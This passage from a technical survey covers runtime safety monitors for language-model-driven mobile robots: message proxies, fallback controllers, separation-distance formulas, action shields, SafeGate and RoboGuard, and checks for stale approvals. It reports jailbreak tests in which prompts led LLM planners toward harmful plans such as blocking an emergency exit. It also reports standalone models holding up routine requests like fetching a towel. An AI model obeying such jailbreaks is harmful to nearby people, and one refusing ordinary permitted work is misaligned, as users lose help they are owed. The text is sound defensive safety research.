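ROSMonitoring, by Ferrando, Cardoso and colleagues, leaves the Master unchanged and renames topics instead. If the planner publishes on "arm_command", a setup script redirects its messages to "arm_command_mon", to which only the monitor subscribes. The monitor sends each message to a separate program, the *oracle*, which evaluates the rule and returns a verdict. The monitor then republishes approved messages under the original name. Because the oracle is separate, designers can change the rule language without rewriting the monitor. ROSMonitoring also runs on several versions of ROS, whereas ROSRV ran on only one, which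 lost support in 2014.

Renaming redirects only the nodes that the designer lists. ROS lets any node publish on any topic, so a diagnostic tool installed later could send messages straight to "arm_command" and bypass the monitor. RVMaster makes this harder because it handles every request to join a topic.

A proxy also has to keep up with the traffic. In a stress test with ten nodes, Ferrando and colleagues found almost no slowdown at 1,000 messages per second. At 5,000, a single monitor made the system nearly four times slower, and messages could arrive seconds late. Using ten monitors, one for each topic, cut the overhead to about 9%, but even ten could not keep up with 10,000 messages per second. A motor command that arrives seconds late is useless or dangerous, so a proxy should handle only the topics its rules need.

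Messages on different topics can also arrive in the wrong order. If the worker leaves the handover point just before the planner requests a handover, the monitor may receive the request first and allow it. *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) solves this by holding messages until at least one has arrived on every monitored topic, then releasing the one with the earliest timestamp. This can cause a deadlock if, for example, the monitor holds a handover request until the arm reports its status, but the arm reports only after receiving the request. Neither message can then be delivered, so designers have to leave one of the two topics out of the ordering.

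### Rejecting and cancelling a ROS 2 action

A handover or a drive lasts several seconds and involves many messages. ROS 2 represents it as an *action*, which has three request-and-reply services (send a goal, get the result, cancel) and two topics (progress and status). A goal identifier links their messages. Paltrinieri and Ferrando's extension of ROSMonitoring uses this identifier to group messages from the same handover.

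When the planner requests a forbidden goal, the monitor does not pass it to the arm's software. It replies with a *rejection*, a valid message that the goal was not accepted, because dropping the request would leave the planner waiting.

To stop a goal that the arm's software has already accepted, the monitor must request a *cancellation* using the goal's identifier. Unlike with a rejected handover, which never starts, the arm may already have moved by then, and the handover ends only when the arm's software acts on the request.

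The extension checks each new goal twice, once when the planner sends it and again when the arm's software replies. If the reply breaks a rule, the monitor cancels the goal and tells the planner that the goal was refused. The monitor can also refuse the planner's cancel requests. The designers of the bench should not use this option for the arm, because the arm keeps moving if the monitor refuses a cancel request.

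The simulated drives described earlier show why such a monitor is useful. The robot was a Husky base with a Kinova arm, and separate software packages controlled navigation and arm movements. Neither package had enough information about the other to prevent conflicts, so the monitor's three rules connect them. In temporal logic, they read:

- G(nav_request → (arm_stowed ∨ arm_carry))
- G(arm_request → ¬navigation_active)
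- G(gripper_open_request → ¬navigation_active)

The value *navigation_active* becomes true when the navigation software accepts a goal and false when it reports that the goal has ended. The monitor therefore refused the arm movement during the drive and allowed it afterwards. Neither package needed any changes.

The two runs tested rejections of arm and gripper requests, but not cancellations or requests to drive with the arm in a forbidden position. The rules also leave a gap. If a drive request arrives just after the arm has started to unfold, the joints may still count as folded. The first rule then allows the drive, and the second doesn't apply because the arm request came earlier. A fourth rule that forbids starting a drive while an arm goal is active would close this gap.

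Paltrinieri and Ferrando measured the overhead with a simple action that computes Fibonacci numbers. They tested 7,600 combinations of settings, five times each, with and without the monitor. The median run took 6.5 times as long with monitoring. In the largest setting, 400 actions took 8.8 seconds instead of 0.9, or about 20 milliseconds more per action.

The ratio makes the delay look worse than it is, because the Fibonacci actions finish almost instantly. On a five-second handover, 20 milliseconds would be only 0.4%. But the test left out the time needed to evaluate rules, since the oracle approved everything without evaluating any. It also ran the actions one after another. All messages to the oracle share one connection, so when the arm and the base are both active, a check on one may have to wait for a check on the other.

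### A switch to a simpler, trusted controller

The Simplex architecture adds a second controller that engineers can verify. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with sorting. A fast but unverified program sorts a list, and a small verified component prevents it from adding or deleting items and checks the result. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but proven program sorts the list instead. Sha also gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the simpler one can handle.

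Two copies of the same controller would not give this protection because, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes, they can share design faults. The backup also doesn't have to do the same job. At the bench, it could slow the robot to a halt without knowing how to deliver a wrench. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this arrangement as a separation of capability from authority, in which the learned controller proposes ambitious behaviour but controls the robot only while the safety conditions hold.

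The difficult part is deciding when to switch. SOTER, a programming framework by Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), has a decision module that runs at a fixed interval, Δ. Each time, it reads the robot's state and applies these rules:

- If the advanced controller is in charge and any possible commands could take the robot out of the safe region within 2Δ, the safe controller takes over.
- If the safe controller is in charge and the robot is far enough inside the safe region, the advanced controller takes over again.
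- Otherwise, nothing changes.

The module looks two intervals ahead because the next check may be one interval away, and the safe controller may need another before it first runs. "Far enough inside" means that no commands could take the robot out of the safe region within 2Δ. This requirement prevents constant switching back and forth. Engineers have to prove that the safe controller keeps the robot in the safe region from any starting point there. They don't have to prove anything about the advanced controller, as long as they know the range of commands it can give.

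The longer the interval between checks, the sooner the robot has to brake. In the earlier braking example, where the robot and the worker approach each other at three metres per second, a robot that reacted instantly would have to start braking when they were 4.5 metres apart. If the module checks every 0.1 seconds, it has to allow for another 0.2 seconds, during which the gap shrinks by 0.6 metres, so it switches at 5.1 metres. If it checked every half second, it would switch at 7.5 metres, and the robot would spend much more of its time driving slowly.

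Desai and colleagues tested SOTER on drones. On a short course, the advanced controller took 10 seconds but could hit obstacles. The safe controller took 24 seconds, and the two together took 14. In 104 hours of simulated flight, the safe controller took over and averted a possible failure 109 times, and the advanced controller was in charge more than 96% of the time.

The tests also had 34 crashes. In each case, the decision module had switched correctly, but the computer didn't run the safe controller in time. One of Sha's requirements is that the trusted component must run on time, and the ordinary operating system in these tests did not guarantee that. Desai and colleagues expect a real-time operating system to prevent such crashes. The tests also assumed accurate position data and known, stationary obstacles, so they don't show how well the approach works around a walking person.

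A robot can have several monitors, each of which switches it to a different safe response. In *SOTER on ROS*, Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020) gave delivery robots separate monitors for collisions, low battery and leaving the permitted area. When more than one raised an alarm, the robot followed a fixed order of priority, with collisions first. The designers had to work out this order by hand.

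The backup also limits what the robot can do. If engineers have proved it safe only at low speeds, the advanced controller must stay at low speeds too. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for mobile robots by switching between several backups and calculating the safe region for the current conditions, which leaves the advanced controller more freedom.

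### A separate safety system

In the third architecture, a separate system watches the robot and can stop it, but never takes over its task. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes one built for a four-wheeled AgileX Scout Mini robot that inspects nuclear waste stores. The system's only rule is that the robot must stop immediately if an obstacle is within five centimetres.

The rule works as follows:

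1. A laser scanner measures the distances to nearby objects, and the robot's software publishes them on a topic called "/scan".
2. A small program outside ROS reads the scan. If the shortest distance is under five centimetres, it registers "too close" and sends a stop signal.
3. A node between the navigation software and the wheels normally forwards speed commands unchanged. After a stop signal, it replaces them with zeros.

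The last step is a message proxy for motor commands, so Safe-ROS combines two of the architectures. The safety program is written in Gwendolen, a language for writing programs in terms of explicit beliefs and plans. It contains a single plan. The navigation software uses other languages, but both systems run on the same computer and read the same "/scan" topic, so a scanner fault can affect both.

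Benjumea and colleagues used three tools to verify the design. FRET translated the requirement from structured English into the formula G(too_close → F stopped), where F means "eventually". The model checker AJPF then examined every possible run of the safety program and confirmed that it satisfies the formula. They used Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker, to prove that a model of the forwarding node sends only zero speeds while a stop is requested and otherwise leaves commands unchanged.

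These proofs cover less than the original rule. The rule includes the word "immediately", but AJPF cannot express deadlines, so the formula uses only "eventually". The formula also concerns the program's beliefs, and the program's plan adds the belief "stopped" right after sending the signal, without measuring whether the wheels have stopped. The Dafny proof applies to a model of the forwarding node, not to the Python code on the robot. It also leaves open when the robot may drive again. In the model, only an explicit message ends the stop, whereas Benjumea and colleagues describe a robot that resumes when the stop signals cease.

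In simulation, the robot had to visit three inspection points and return to its starting position. The safety system stopped it so often that the team had to adjust the navigation software, and the system still intervened several times after that. In the laboratory, the team moved cones and barrels away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving, and the robot stopped every time. Benjumea and colleagues point out that stopping does not guarantee safety, since the robot may stop beside a hazard.

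Five centimetres would be far too little at the bench. At the braking rate in the earlier example, a robot driving at 0.5 metres per second needs 12.5 centimetres to stop, even if the worker stands still. A lost connection would also be a problem, because the forwarding node in Safe-ROS passes commands on unless it receives a stop signal. If the safety program crashes, the robot keeps driving. In the cell built by Ding and colleagues, the robot stands still if it loses contact with the safety controller. The robot at the bench should do the same, although this would cause a false stop whenever the wireless link fails.

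### Matching architectures to rules

The four bench rules need more than one architecture. A proxy suits the handover and restart rules because each concerns a request it can recognise. It suits the slow-down rule poorly because the robot can break that rule without receiving a new command. A switch can handle that rule because its decision module checks the situation at regular intervals. For the marked-zone rule, a separate system that stops the arm needs the least software.

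| Architecture | Rules it suits | Use at the bench | Rules it does not suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message proxy (ROSRV, ROSMonitoring) | Which requests the robot may carry out, in what order and from which source | Handover rule, restart rule, and refusing to start the arm while someone is in the marked zone | Dangers that can arise without a new message |
| Switch to a trusted controller (Simplex, SOTER) | Limits on distance, speed or battery charge that a proven backup can maintain | Slow-down rule | Rules about the purpose of an action or a person's identity |
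| Separate safety system (Safe-ROS) | A few simple conditions that always call for a stop | Stopping the arm when someone enters the marked zone | Rules with many exceptions, and situations where stopping is dangerous |

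## Checking a proposed action before the robot carries it out

Wherever it sits in the software, a monitor that checks proposed actions goes through the same steps. Suppose the planner requests a handover of the torque wrench:

1. The monitor receives the request, with details such as the tool, the target position and the speed of the arm.
2. It reads the current state: where the worker is, where the arm is, whether the base is moving, and how old each reading is.
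3. It selects the rules that apply. The handover rule does, and so does the slow-down rule, because the arm will move near a person. The restart rule does not.
4. It predicts what the action would change, such as how close the arm will come to the worker.
5. It reaches a verdict for each rule: allowed, violated or not yet known.
6. It forwards the request if every rule allows it. If a small change such as a lower speed would be enough, it modifies the request. Otherwise it refuses and starts a fallback action, or asks a person if the answer depends on something only a person can tell.

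An approval covers only the state that the monitor read in the second step, so it can expire before the arm moves.

The monitor's response to missing information should depend on what is missing. If the worker's speed is missing, the monitor can assume the fastest plausible speed and continue. If it has no recent position for the worker, it can't confirm that the worker is at the handover point, so it should refuse the handover. If the instruction was "bring the bottle" and there are two bottles, it has to ask which one.

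When a scanner detects no people, the aisle may be empty, or a trolley may be blocking the scanner's view. In a test of RoboGuard, the plan checker by Ravichandran and colleagues, the robot's map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard placed no restrictions on the robot's movements. It generated a rule against collisions only after the robot had found somebody. At the bench, the monitor should treat any area hidden from the sensors as occupied.

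### A check with numbers: the protective separation distance

For a robot that moves near people, the prediction often comes down to one distance. The *protective separation distance* is the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop before it reaches an approaching person. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066 as:

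`S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r`

Suppose the worker walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot that moves at 1.0 metres per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop, and it covers 0.15 metres while braking.

| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| `S_h` | How far the person walks before the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
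| `S_r` | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| `S_s` | How far the robot moves while braking | Given | 0.15 m |
| `C`, `Z_d`, `Z_r` | How far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it, plus errors in the measured positions of person and robot | Given, together | 0.30 m |
| `S_p` | Protective separation distance | Sum | **1.19 m** |

The formula is now in ISO 10218-2, the part of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) that covers complete robot installations. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new edition moved the separation formulas into Annex L and made them binding. When a robot arm is mounted on a mobile platform, the standard does not cover hazards from the platform's movement. At the bench, the designers can use the same formula for the moving base,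 but they have to look elsewhere for its requirements.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. The 1.6 metres per second comes from another standard, ISO 13855, which sets that speed for a walking person. As Ding and colleagues note, that standard uses 2.0 metres per second for a reaching hand or arm, which would raise the distance to 1.35 metres. Gentler braking has a larger effect. If the robot slowed by only one metre per second each second, as in the earlier braking example, it would need one second and half a metre to stop, and the distance would grow to 2.66 metres.

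The reaction time must also be a worst-case value. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* points out that it has to include the longest time the software may take and allow for hardware faults. SLEEC@run.time took up to 0.104 seconds to select an obligation, so a monitor with that delay would already have exceeded the 0.1 seconds by the time the brakes received a command.

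The gap between the person and the robot keeps shrinking while the robot brakes, so *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) predicts the smallest gap during the whole manoeuvre. It assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant during that short time and relies on the safety margin to cover irregular movements. In the example, a gap of 1.19 metres shrinks to 0.30 metres by the time the robot stops, and intrusion and measurement errors may use up all of the remaining distance.

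The monitor also has to use the speed the planner has requested, not the robot's current speed. While the robot stands still, its braking time and distance are zero, so the formula gives a minimum separation of only 0.46 metres. A worker 0.8 metres away is far enough from the stationary robot, but too close for it to start moving at one metre per second.

### Lowering the speed instead of refusing

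The monitor can allow that movement at a lower speed instead of refusing it. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) calculates the highest safe speed from the current distance between the robot and the worker. With the braking rate from the example, a robot moving at speed *v* needs a distance of 0.46 + 0.58*v* + 0.15*v*² metres. If the worker is 0.9 metres away, the highest safe speed is about 0.65 metres per second.

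Negri's speed limits for the slow-down rule are stricter than the formula when the worker is between 0.79 metres and one metre away, because they allow only 0.5 metres per second within one metre. The formula is stricter when the worker is closer than 0.79 metres. It is also stricter just outside one metre, where it allows only 0.78 metres per second and Negri's limits allow 1.0. The monitor should calculate both limits and apply the lower one.

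A simpler method doesn't require measuring the worker's speed. The robot cells in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) have an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot stops when someone enters the inner field and runs at normal speed when the outer one is clear. When someone is only in the outer field, the robot's speed increases linearly with their distance. If the fields at the bench ended at 1.19 and 2.19 metres, the robot would move at half its normal speed when the worker was 1.69 metres away.

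Each of these checks would stop the robot from handing a worker a wrench, because the arm has to move within reach of the worker's hand. For this last stretch, the standard offers a second method, *power and force limiting*, which allows contact if the arm moves slowly enough to keep the impact below a limit for the body part it touches. The monitor therefore needs one distance rule for ordinary arm movements and another that replaces it during an approved handover.

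### Shields: checking the order of actions

Other rules concern the order of actions. In reinforcement learning, a *shield* is a component that blocks an agent's unsafe actions. One common type checks each proposed action against a state machine built from temporal-logic rules, much as RoboGuard checks a whole plan.

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes a safety shield for robots controlled by language models. A designer writes rules in English, such as not picking up the pie before the fish is in the fridge. A language model translates the rules into temporal logic, and an expert checks the formulas. An ordinary program then compares each proposed action with the rules.

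Safety Chip also rejects some actions that break no rule yet. It accepts an action only if the state machine can still reach a state that satisfies all the rules. Suppose the bench robot must return every can of solvent to its cabinet, but must stay away from the cabinet after visiting the grinding station, where it may pick up hot metal dust. If it drives to the grinding station with a can in its gripper, it breaks neither rule on arrival, but it can no longer obey both. Safety Chip would therefore reject the drive, which a check of the next action alone would allow.

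The same method detects when the robot has not done everything the rules require. In one example, the planner reported that its task was complete after putting a book on a shelf. Safety Chip rejected this because the rules also required the robot to take the mail to an office table and go to the television.

Yang, Raman and colleagues tested the system on 20 simulated household tasks with up to five rules each:

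| Planner | Runs without a violation | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 30–38% | 90–94% |
| Rules given to the planner as text | 54–62% | 96–100% |
| Safety Chip, formulas not checked by an expert | 84–94% | 76–88% |
| Safety Chip, formulas checked by an expert | 100% | 98% |

The ranges cover two sets of tests, one with rules about rooms only and one with rules about both rooms and objects. On a real Spot robot with up to ten rules, Safety Chip again prevented every violation, while the planner that received the rules as text broke at least one rule in 66% of runs.

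The 100% result is less impressive because the system used the same formulas to block actions and to score the runs, and because it had correct information about where everything was. The more useful findings are that the robot still completed nearly all its tasks and that mistakes in unchecked formulas caused both violations and failed tasks.

### Simulating what happens to the robot and the person

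A shield can refuse a harmful action, but it can't help when the harm comes from doing nothing. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, address this with an *ethical layer* that simulates the consequences of each option for both robot and human:

1. The robot's ordinary controller proposes several tasks, and the layer simulates where robot and person would end up in each case.
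2. If the person would come too close to danger in all of them, the layer generates three new options. Each sends the robot to a different point on the person's path, where it can get in the way.
3. The layer simulates these options too and selects the best one.
4. A recorder stores the positions, predictions and reasons with the time of each.

The team used Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as a test case for ranking the options. The layer first compares how far each option keeps the person from danger, then how well it achieves the robot's objective, then how safe it is for the robot. If two options are both good enough on one criterion, the layer compares them on the next.

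The tests used two small humanoid robots, one of which played the human. In one trial, the ethical robot's goal was an object marked as dangerous. The "human" was standing still and had given no order, so only the robot's own safety was at stake. The layer sent the robot to a safe object instead. The team also used a model checker to test the decision rules against every combination of inputs. This shows that the layer chooses correctly given its predictions, but not that the predictions are right.

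The predictions assume that the person walks in a straight line to whichever object lies closest to that line and doesn't know which objects are dangerous. But workers at a bench turn round, hesitate and usually know the hazards. A record of past violations might change what the robot should assume about them.

The layer's speed is another limitation. It updates its choice about once a second, which was enough in the tests because the "human" moved at two centimetres per second. Between two updates, a worker walking at 1.6 metres per second covers more than the separation distance. At the bench, such a layer could help choose between tasks, but it could not replace the distance check. Any plan to step into a worker's path would still have to pass that check.

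### SafeGate: looking for hazards that no rule mentions

Shields and distance checks apply rules written in advance. But an instruction like "bring the hot coffee to my daughter" may be dangerous because of something no rule mentions, such as the daughter's age. SafeGate, the instruction check by Obi and colleagues, uses a language model to look for such hazards.

The model receives the instruction, a description of the surroundings, what is known about the person and a list of the robot's abilities. It examines the task by itself, then in these surroundings, then for this person. Each time it looks for four kinds of hazard: physical harm, psychological harm, tasks beyond the robot's abilities, and dangers the robot would leave behind, such as a box on the stairs. It rates how severe each hazard is, whether the robot can prevent it and how certain the finding is. It also lists missing facts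 and marks the critical ones.

SafeGate then matches each hazard with a template from a library that people have written, based on ISO 13482, a standard for personal care robots. The template contains the conditions that would prevent the hazard. A program with fixed rules makes the decision by going down this list and stopping at the first line that applies:

| Order | Situation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
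| 1 | A severe hazard cannot be prevented | Reject |
| 2 | It is unclear whether a severe hazard can be prevented | Defer and ask a person |
| 3 | A hazard matches no template | Defer until somebody adds a template |
| 4 | A critical fact is missing | Defer and ask a person |
| 5 | The model is unsure about a hazard of the highest severity | Defer and ask a person |
| 6 | None of the above | Authorise |

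SafeGate can run the analysis again after a person answers a question. An answer can't resolve the third case, because without a template the system has no conditions to enforce.

For an authorised task, SafeGate combines the conditions from the templates into a task safety contract. A contract for bringing the torque wrench to the bench might look like this:

- **Invariant**, which must hold throughout: the gripper stays closed while the base is moving.
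- **Guard**, which must hold before a particular action: the worker is at the handover point before the gripper opens.
- **Abort condition**, which stops the task at once: someone touches the arm while it is moving.

The planner receives the contract as part of its instructions and writes a plan. Before the robot carries out the plan, a program works out the state after each action and checks it against the contract. During the task, a monitor checks the guards and abort conditions before each action, and the invariants and abort conditions after it.

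A monitor that runs only before and after an action would miss a worker who crosses the robot's path halfway through a ten-second drive to the bench. The contract therefore needs a faster check alongside it, such as the one for separation distance.

#### What the tests measured

Obi and colleagues tested the first part of SafeGate, up to the decision, on 230 written commands. They compared it with RoboGuard, with SELP, a planner that extracts constraints from the command, and with two language models that received the same information and a custom prompt:

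| System | Safe commands authorised | Unsafe commands authorised | Ambiguous commands deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot defer |

SafeGate was the only system that blocked all 100 unsafe commands and still authorised more than 90% of the safe ones. The language models also blocked every unsafe command, but they held up routine requests such as fetching a towel.

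SafeGate did worse on ambiguous commands, where the right response is to ask for clarification. It asked about only 28.3% of them, far fewer than GPT-4o alone. Obi and colleagues say SafeGate authorised the commands it could resolve through its analysis, but a wrong guess about the contents of a bottle could still hurt someone. The 0% for unsafe commands does not include these cases.

SafeGate also blocked all 30 hazardous tasks in a simulated household, whereas RoboGuard authorised 28 of them. In ten tasks, the danger came from a combination of individually harmless things. In another ten, important information was missing, and in the last ten, the robot would have left a danger behind. A system that refused everything would have scored just as well, because the test included no safe tasks. The team also ran the contracts and the runtime monitor on a real robot but reported only that they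 were useful, without measurements.

### RoboGuard and the limits of a model's judgement

RoboGuard did poorly in that comparison, but it let through very few harmful plans in its own tests, which had a different purpose. Ravichandran and colleagues tested whether RoboGuard could withstand *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a language model into ignoring its safety training. They used seven harmful tasks, such as blocking an emergency exit or knocking a shelf onto someone, in ten wordings each and in three kinds of surroundings.

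RoboGuard cut the rate at which the strongest attack led to a harmful plan from 92.3% to 2.3%, and the robot could still carry out all ten safe tasks. The rate rose to 5.2% when attackers had full access to RoboGuard's internal state. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to zero.

These harmful tasks clearly break at least one of the three general rules that RoboGuard started with: protect privacy, do not physically harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas. Many of the dangers in SafeGate's tests came from missing information or later consequences, which such rules do not mention. Obi and colleagues both wrote SafeGate's templates and supplied the test commands, so SafeGate may do less well on commands from other sources.

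Ravichandran and colleagues proved that the plan RoboGuard returns always satisfies RoboGuard's formulas, whatever the planner proposes. Its failures therefore came from the formulas, which a language model writes. In some cases, the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. When the team stopped the model from reasoning step by step but kept the same program for comparing plans with formulas, successful attacks rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. They rose to 25.7% when the team also made the model's output more random.

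All three systems divide the work between a language model and a deterministic program, which always gives the same answer for the same input:

| | Safety Chip | RoboGuard | SafeGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it checks** | Each next action | The whole plan | The instruction, the plan and each action |
| **What depends on a model's judgement** | Translating the rules and explaining refusals | Turning general rules into formulas for the current scene | Finding and rating hazards, and noticing missing facts |
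| **What is deterministic** | Comparing actions with the formulas | Comparing the plan with the formulas and replacing it if necessary | The decision, the contract, the plan check and the runtime monitor |
| **When an expert can correct the model** | Before the robot starts | Not during normal operation | Not during normal operation, except when SafeGate asks |

A deterministic program can still make the wrong decision if a model gives it the wrong input. For example, SafeGate's program may authorise a task if its model rates an unpreventable hazard as preventable. The tests used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are several generations old. Current models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but nobody could rule them out in advance, whereas an expert can read a fixed set of formulas before the robot moves.

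The bench needs only a few rules, and they rarely change. Safety Chip's approach suits them best, with a separate check for distance and speed. A hazard search like SafeGate's would help with unusual instructions, such as a request to bring a chemical the robot has never carried.

### Choosing a fallback action

When the monitor rejects an action, the robot usually stops, but stopping can leave it in a dangerous position. The 2025 standard distinguishes a blow, after which the body part can move away, from clamping, in which it cannot. An arm that has clamped a worker's hand against the bench may keep pressing on it after the arm stops.

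Moving can be the wrong choice too. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, describe a self-driving taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. Its perception software had misjudged the situation, and the planner pulled over instead of staying where it was. A fallback action that involves movement therefore needs its own check, and designers should prepare one for each phase of the task. At the bench, they might choose these:

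| What the robot is doing | Fallback action | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Driving towards the worker | Slow down, then stop | The robot has wheels and stays upright |
| Unfolding its arm across the aisle | Fold the arm slowly if the space is clear, otherwise stop | A stopped arm may block the worker's way out |
| Handing over a wrench that the worker is already holding | Hold still and open the gripper once the worker has the weight | Opening it earlier could drop the wrench, and pulling back could injure the worker |
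| Pressing a hand against the bench | Reverse the last movement slowly | A stopped arm may keep pressing |

SafeGate's runtime monitor would not allow the last of these. Once it halts a task, it rejects every further action so that the planner can't override the stop. This is a sensible precaution against a faulty planner, but a robot at the bench needs an exception for fallback actions the designers approved in advance.

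### Telling the planner why, and ending the attempts

If the monitor reports only that it has refused an action, the planner may propose a very similar one. To avoid this, Yang, Raman and colleagues use a language model to explain why their monitor, Safety Chip, blocked the action. The model receives the rules, the action and the facts that the action would have changed, and writes a short explanation that is passed to the planner before it chooses again.

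In one example, the robot had to enter the bedroom before the living room, and the living room before the bathroom. The planner first proposed going straight to the bathroom. After the monitor refused and explained why, the planner proposed the living room. After a second refusal and explanation, it chose the bedroom and completed the task. It needed two refusals because each explanation covered only one rule.

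A model can correctly refuse an action but explain the refusal incorrectly. SafeGate's plan check instead produces a fixed record of the step, the action and the condition that failed. A monitor at the bench could send such a record with any explanation, so that an incorrect explanation does not mislead the planner.

A planner may never find a permitted plan, even with good explanations. SafeGate allows a fixed number of repairs and then rejects the task. Yang, Raman and colleagues ran three tests in which the robot's task contradicted its rules. Safety Chip abandoned the task without breaking any rules, while two planners without it tried to complete the task and broke them.

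At the bench, the monitor should count refusals across the whole task, since the planner could otherwise restart the count by slightly changing the arm's speed. It should also distinguish actions that may be allowed later from those that are not allowed at all. If the worker is across the aisle, the refusal can include the condition for trying again, "worker at the handover point", so that the planner can wait for that event instead of repeating its request ten times a second. If the robot has been told to bring a part it isn't allowed to carry, waiting won't help, so the monitor should refer the task to a person after the first refusal.

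## Keeping an approval valid until the robot moves

A monitor approves an action on the basis of what it has just read, and the robot acts a little later. Suppose the conveyor at the bench has stopped to wait for a part while the rest of the line is running. The planner may restart the conveyor in this situation. Once somebody has paused the whole line, however, the restart rule applies, and only the supervisor may start it again. The following can then happen in about a second:

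| Time | Event | Line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 s | The planner reads the state of the line and starts to work out its next step | Running |
| 1.00 s | The planner requests a restart of the conveyor | Running |
| 1.01 s | The monitor finds that the line is running and approves the request | Running |
| 1.02 s | The worker pauses the line to clear a jam | Paused |
| 1.04 s | The approved command reaches the controller, and the conveyor starts | Paused |

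The approval was correct at 1.01 seconds but no longer correct when the conveyor moved. Acting on this *stale approval* could injure the worker's hand.

*Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with almost the same example. It also analyses a production log to measure how often a machine's state changes after a decision. For decisions made at random moments while a machine was idle, the machine had left that state within a minute in 0.13% of cases and within an hour in 5.4%. For decisions made just as a machine became idle, the figures were 14% and 43%. The log comes from one workshop, so the rates may not apply elsewhere, but the machine's state is clearly more likely to change before a request is carried out if the request has to wait for a person's confirmation.

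### What a command has to declare

D'Agati and colleagues built XAIR, a program that rechecks commands shortly before it releases them. Instead of a bare command, the planner sends an *action intent*, which also states the assumptions behind the command. For the conveyor, it would contain:

- **Action and target:** restart the conveyor at the bench
- **Decision time:** when the planner made the decision
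- **Freshness window:** how old the decision may be at the first check
- **Deadline:** how old it may be at release
- **Preconditions:** the line is running and the gripper is open

XAIR compares the preconditions with a stored copy of the factory's state when the intent arrives, and again just before release. If the store is unavailable or a value is missing, XAIR refuses the intent. The age limits need a margin because the planner and XAIR may run on computers whose clocks differ. If the clocks can differ by 50 milliseconds and the deadline is 500 milliseconds, XAIR should reject anything that appears more than 450 milliseconds old.

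A planner can also leave out an essential precondition. In the tests, XAIR released every restart that lacked the line-state condition, even though an operator had paused the line. It stopped doing so when the operator's policy added the condition to all restarts. At the bench, the monitor's designers should therefore write the essential preconditions, and the planner should not be able to remove them.

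A monitor should refuse a doubtful restart command, but refusing a doubtful stop command is dangerous. XAIR lets ordinary stop commands through without checking their age or preconditions, and emergency stops bypass it altogether. Each ordinary stop also invalidates earlier commands to the same machine. Without this invalidation, XAIR released 238 of 330 test restarts after a stop that should have prevented them, compared with none when it was included.

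### Why the controller must make the last check

The conveyor's controller is a small industrial computer that repeats a short cycle, called a *scan*, in which it reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs. The controller holds the authoritative state of the line, so a pause takes effect there first. XAIR's store receives a copy of that state slightly later, and an approved command then takes time to reach the controller. The check can miss a pause if the copy is out of date when XAIR reads it, or if the worker presses the button while the command is on its way.

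A faster check shortens this unprotected interval but cannot remove it. D'Agati and colleagues also tried checking an intent and recording its approval in one indivisible step. This gives approvals and state changes a definite order in the store, which helps with later investigations, but the interval remains. It disappears only if the controller checks its own state in the same scan that would start the conveyor. The controller then refuses any command that comes after a pause, while a pause that comes after the command stops the conveyor.

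The controller can make this check in two ways. A simple *interlock* tests whether the line is running now. A *version-conditional command* carries a number that identifies the state on which XAIR based its approval, and the controller executes the command only if the number is still current. The difference shows when somebody pauses the line and then undoes the pause:

1. XAIR approves the restart while the line is running at version 41.
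2. The worker pauses the line, which advances the version to 42.
3. The supervisor restarts the line, which advances it to 43.
4. The approved command arrives with the number 41.

The interlock alone would start the conveyor because the line is running. With the version check, the controller refuses because version 41 is no longer current. The worker may have removed a part or moved the gripper during the pause, so the planner should check again before restarting anything. Refusing causes little disruption at the bench because the planner can send a new request.

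Version numbers must never repeat while an old command could still arrive. One controller's test program did not meet this requirement because its counter reset to zero after a restart and wrapped round after about 327 seconds.

#### How many pauses escaped

D'Agati and colleagues tested XAIR on six hardware configurations, ranging from a single server to computers on a wide-area network and small embedded boards. The most detailed results come from a configuration that ran each component in its own container with a simulated network between them. The experimenters paused the line shortly after the planner had submitted a restart, and in a second test they also undid the pause:

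| What the controller does with an approved command | Executed while the line was paused | Executed after a pause that had been undone |
|---|---|---|
| Executes it without a check | 567 of 1,100 | 277 of 1,000 |
| Applies an interlock | 0 of 1,100 | 285 of 1,000 |
| Compares versions | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 |
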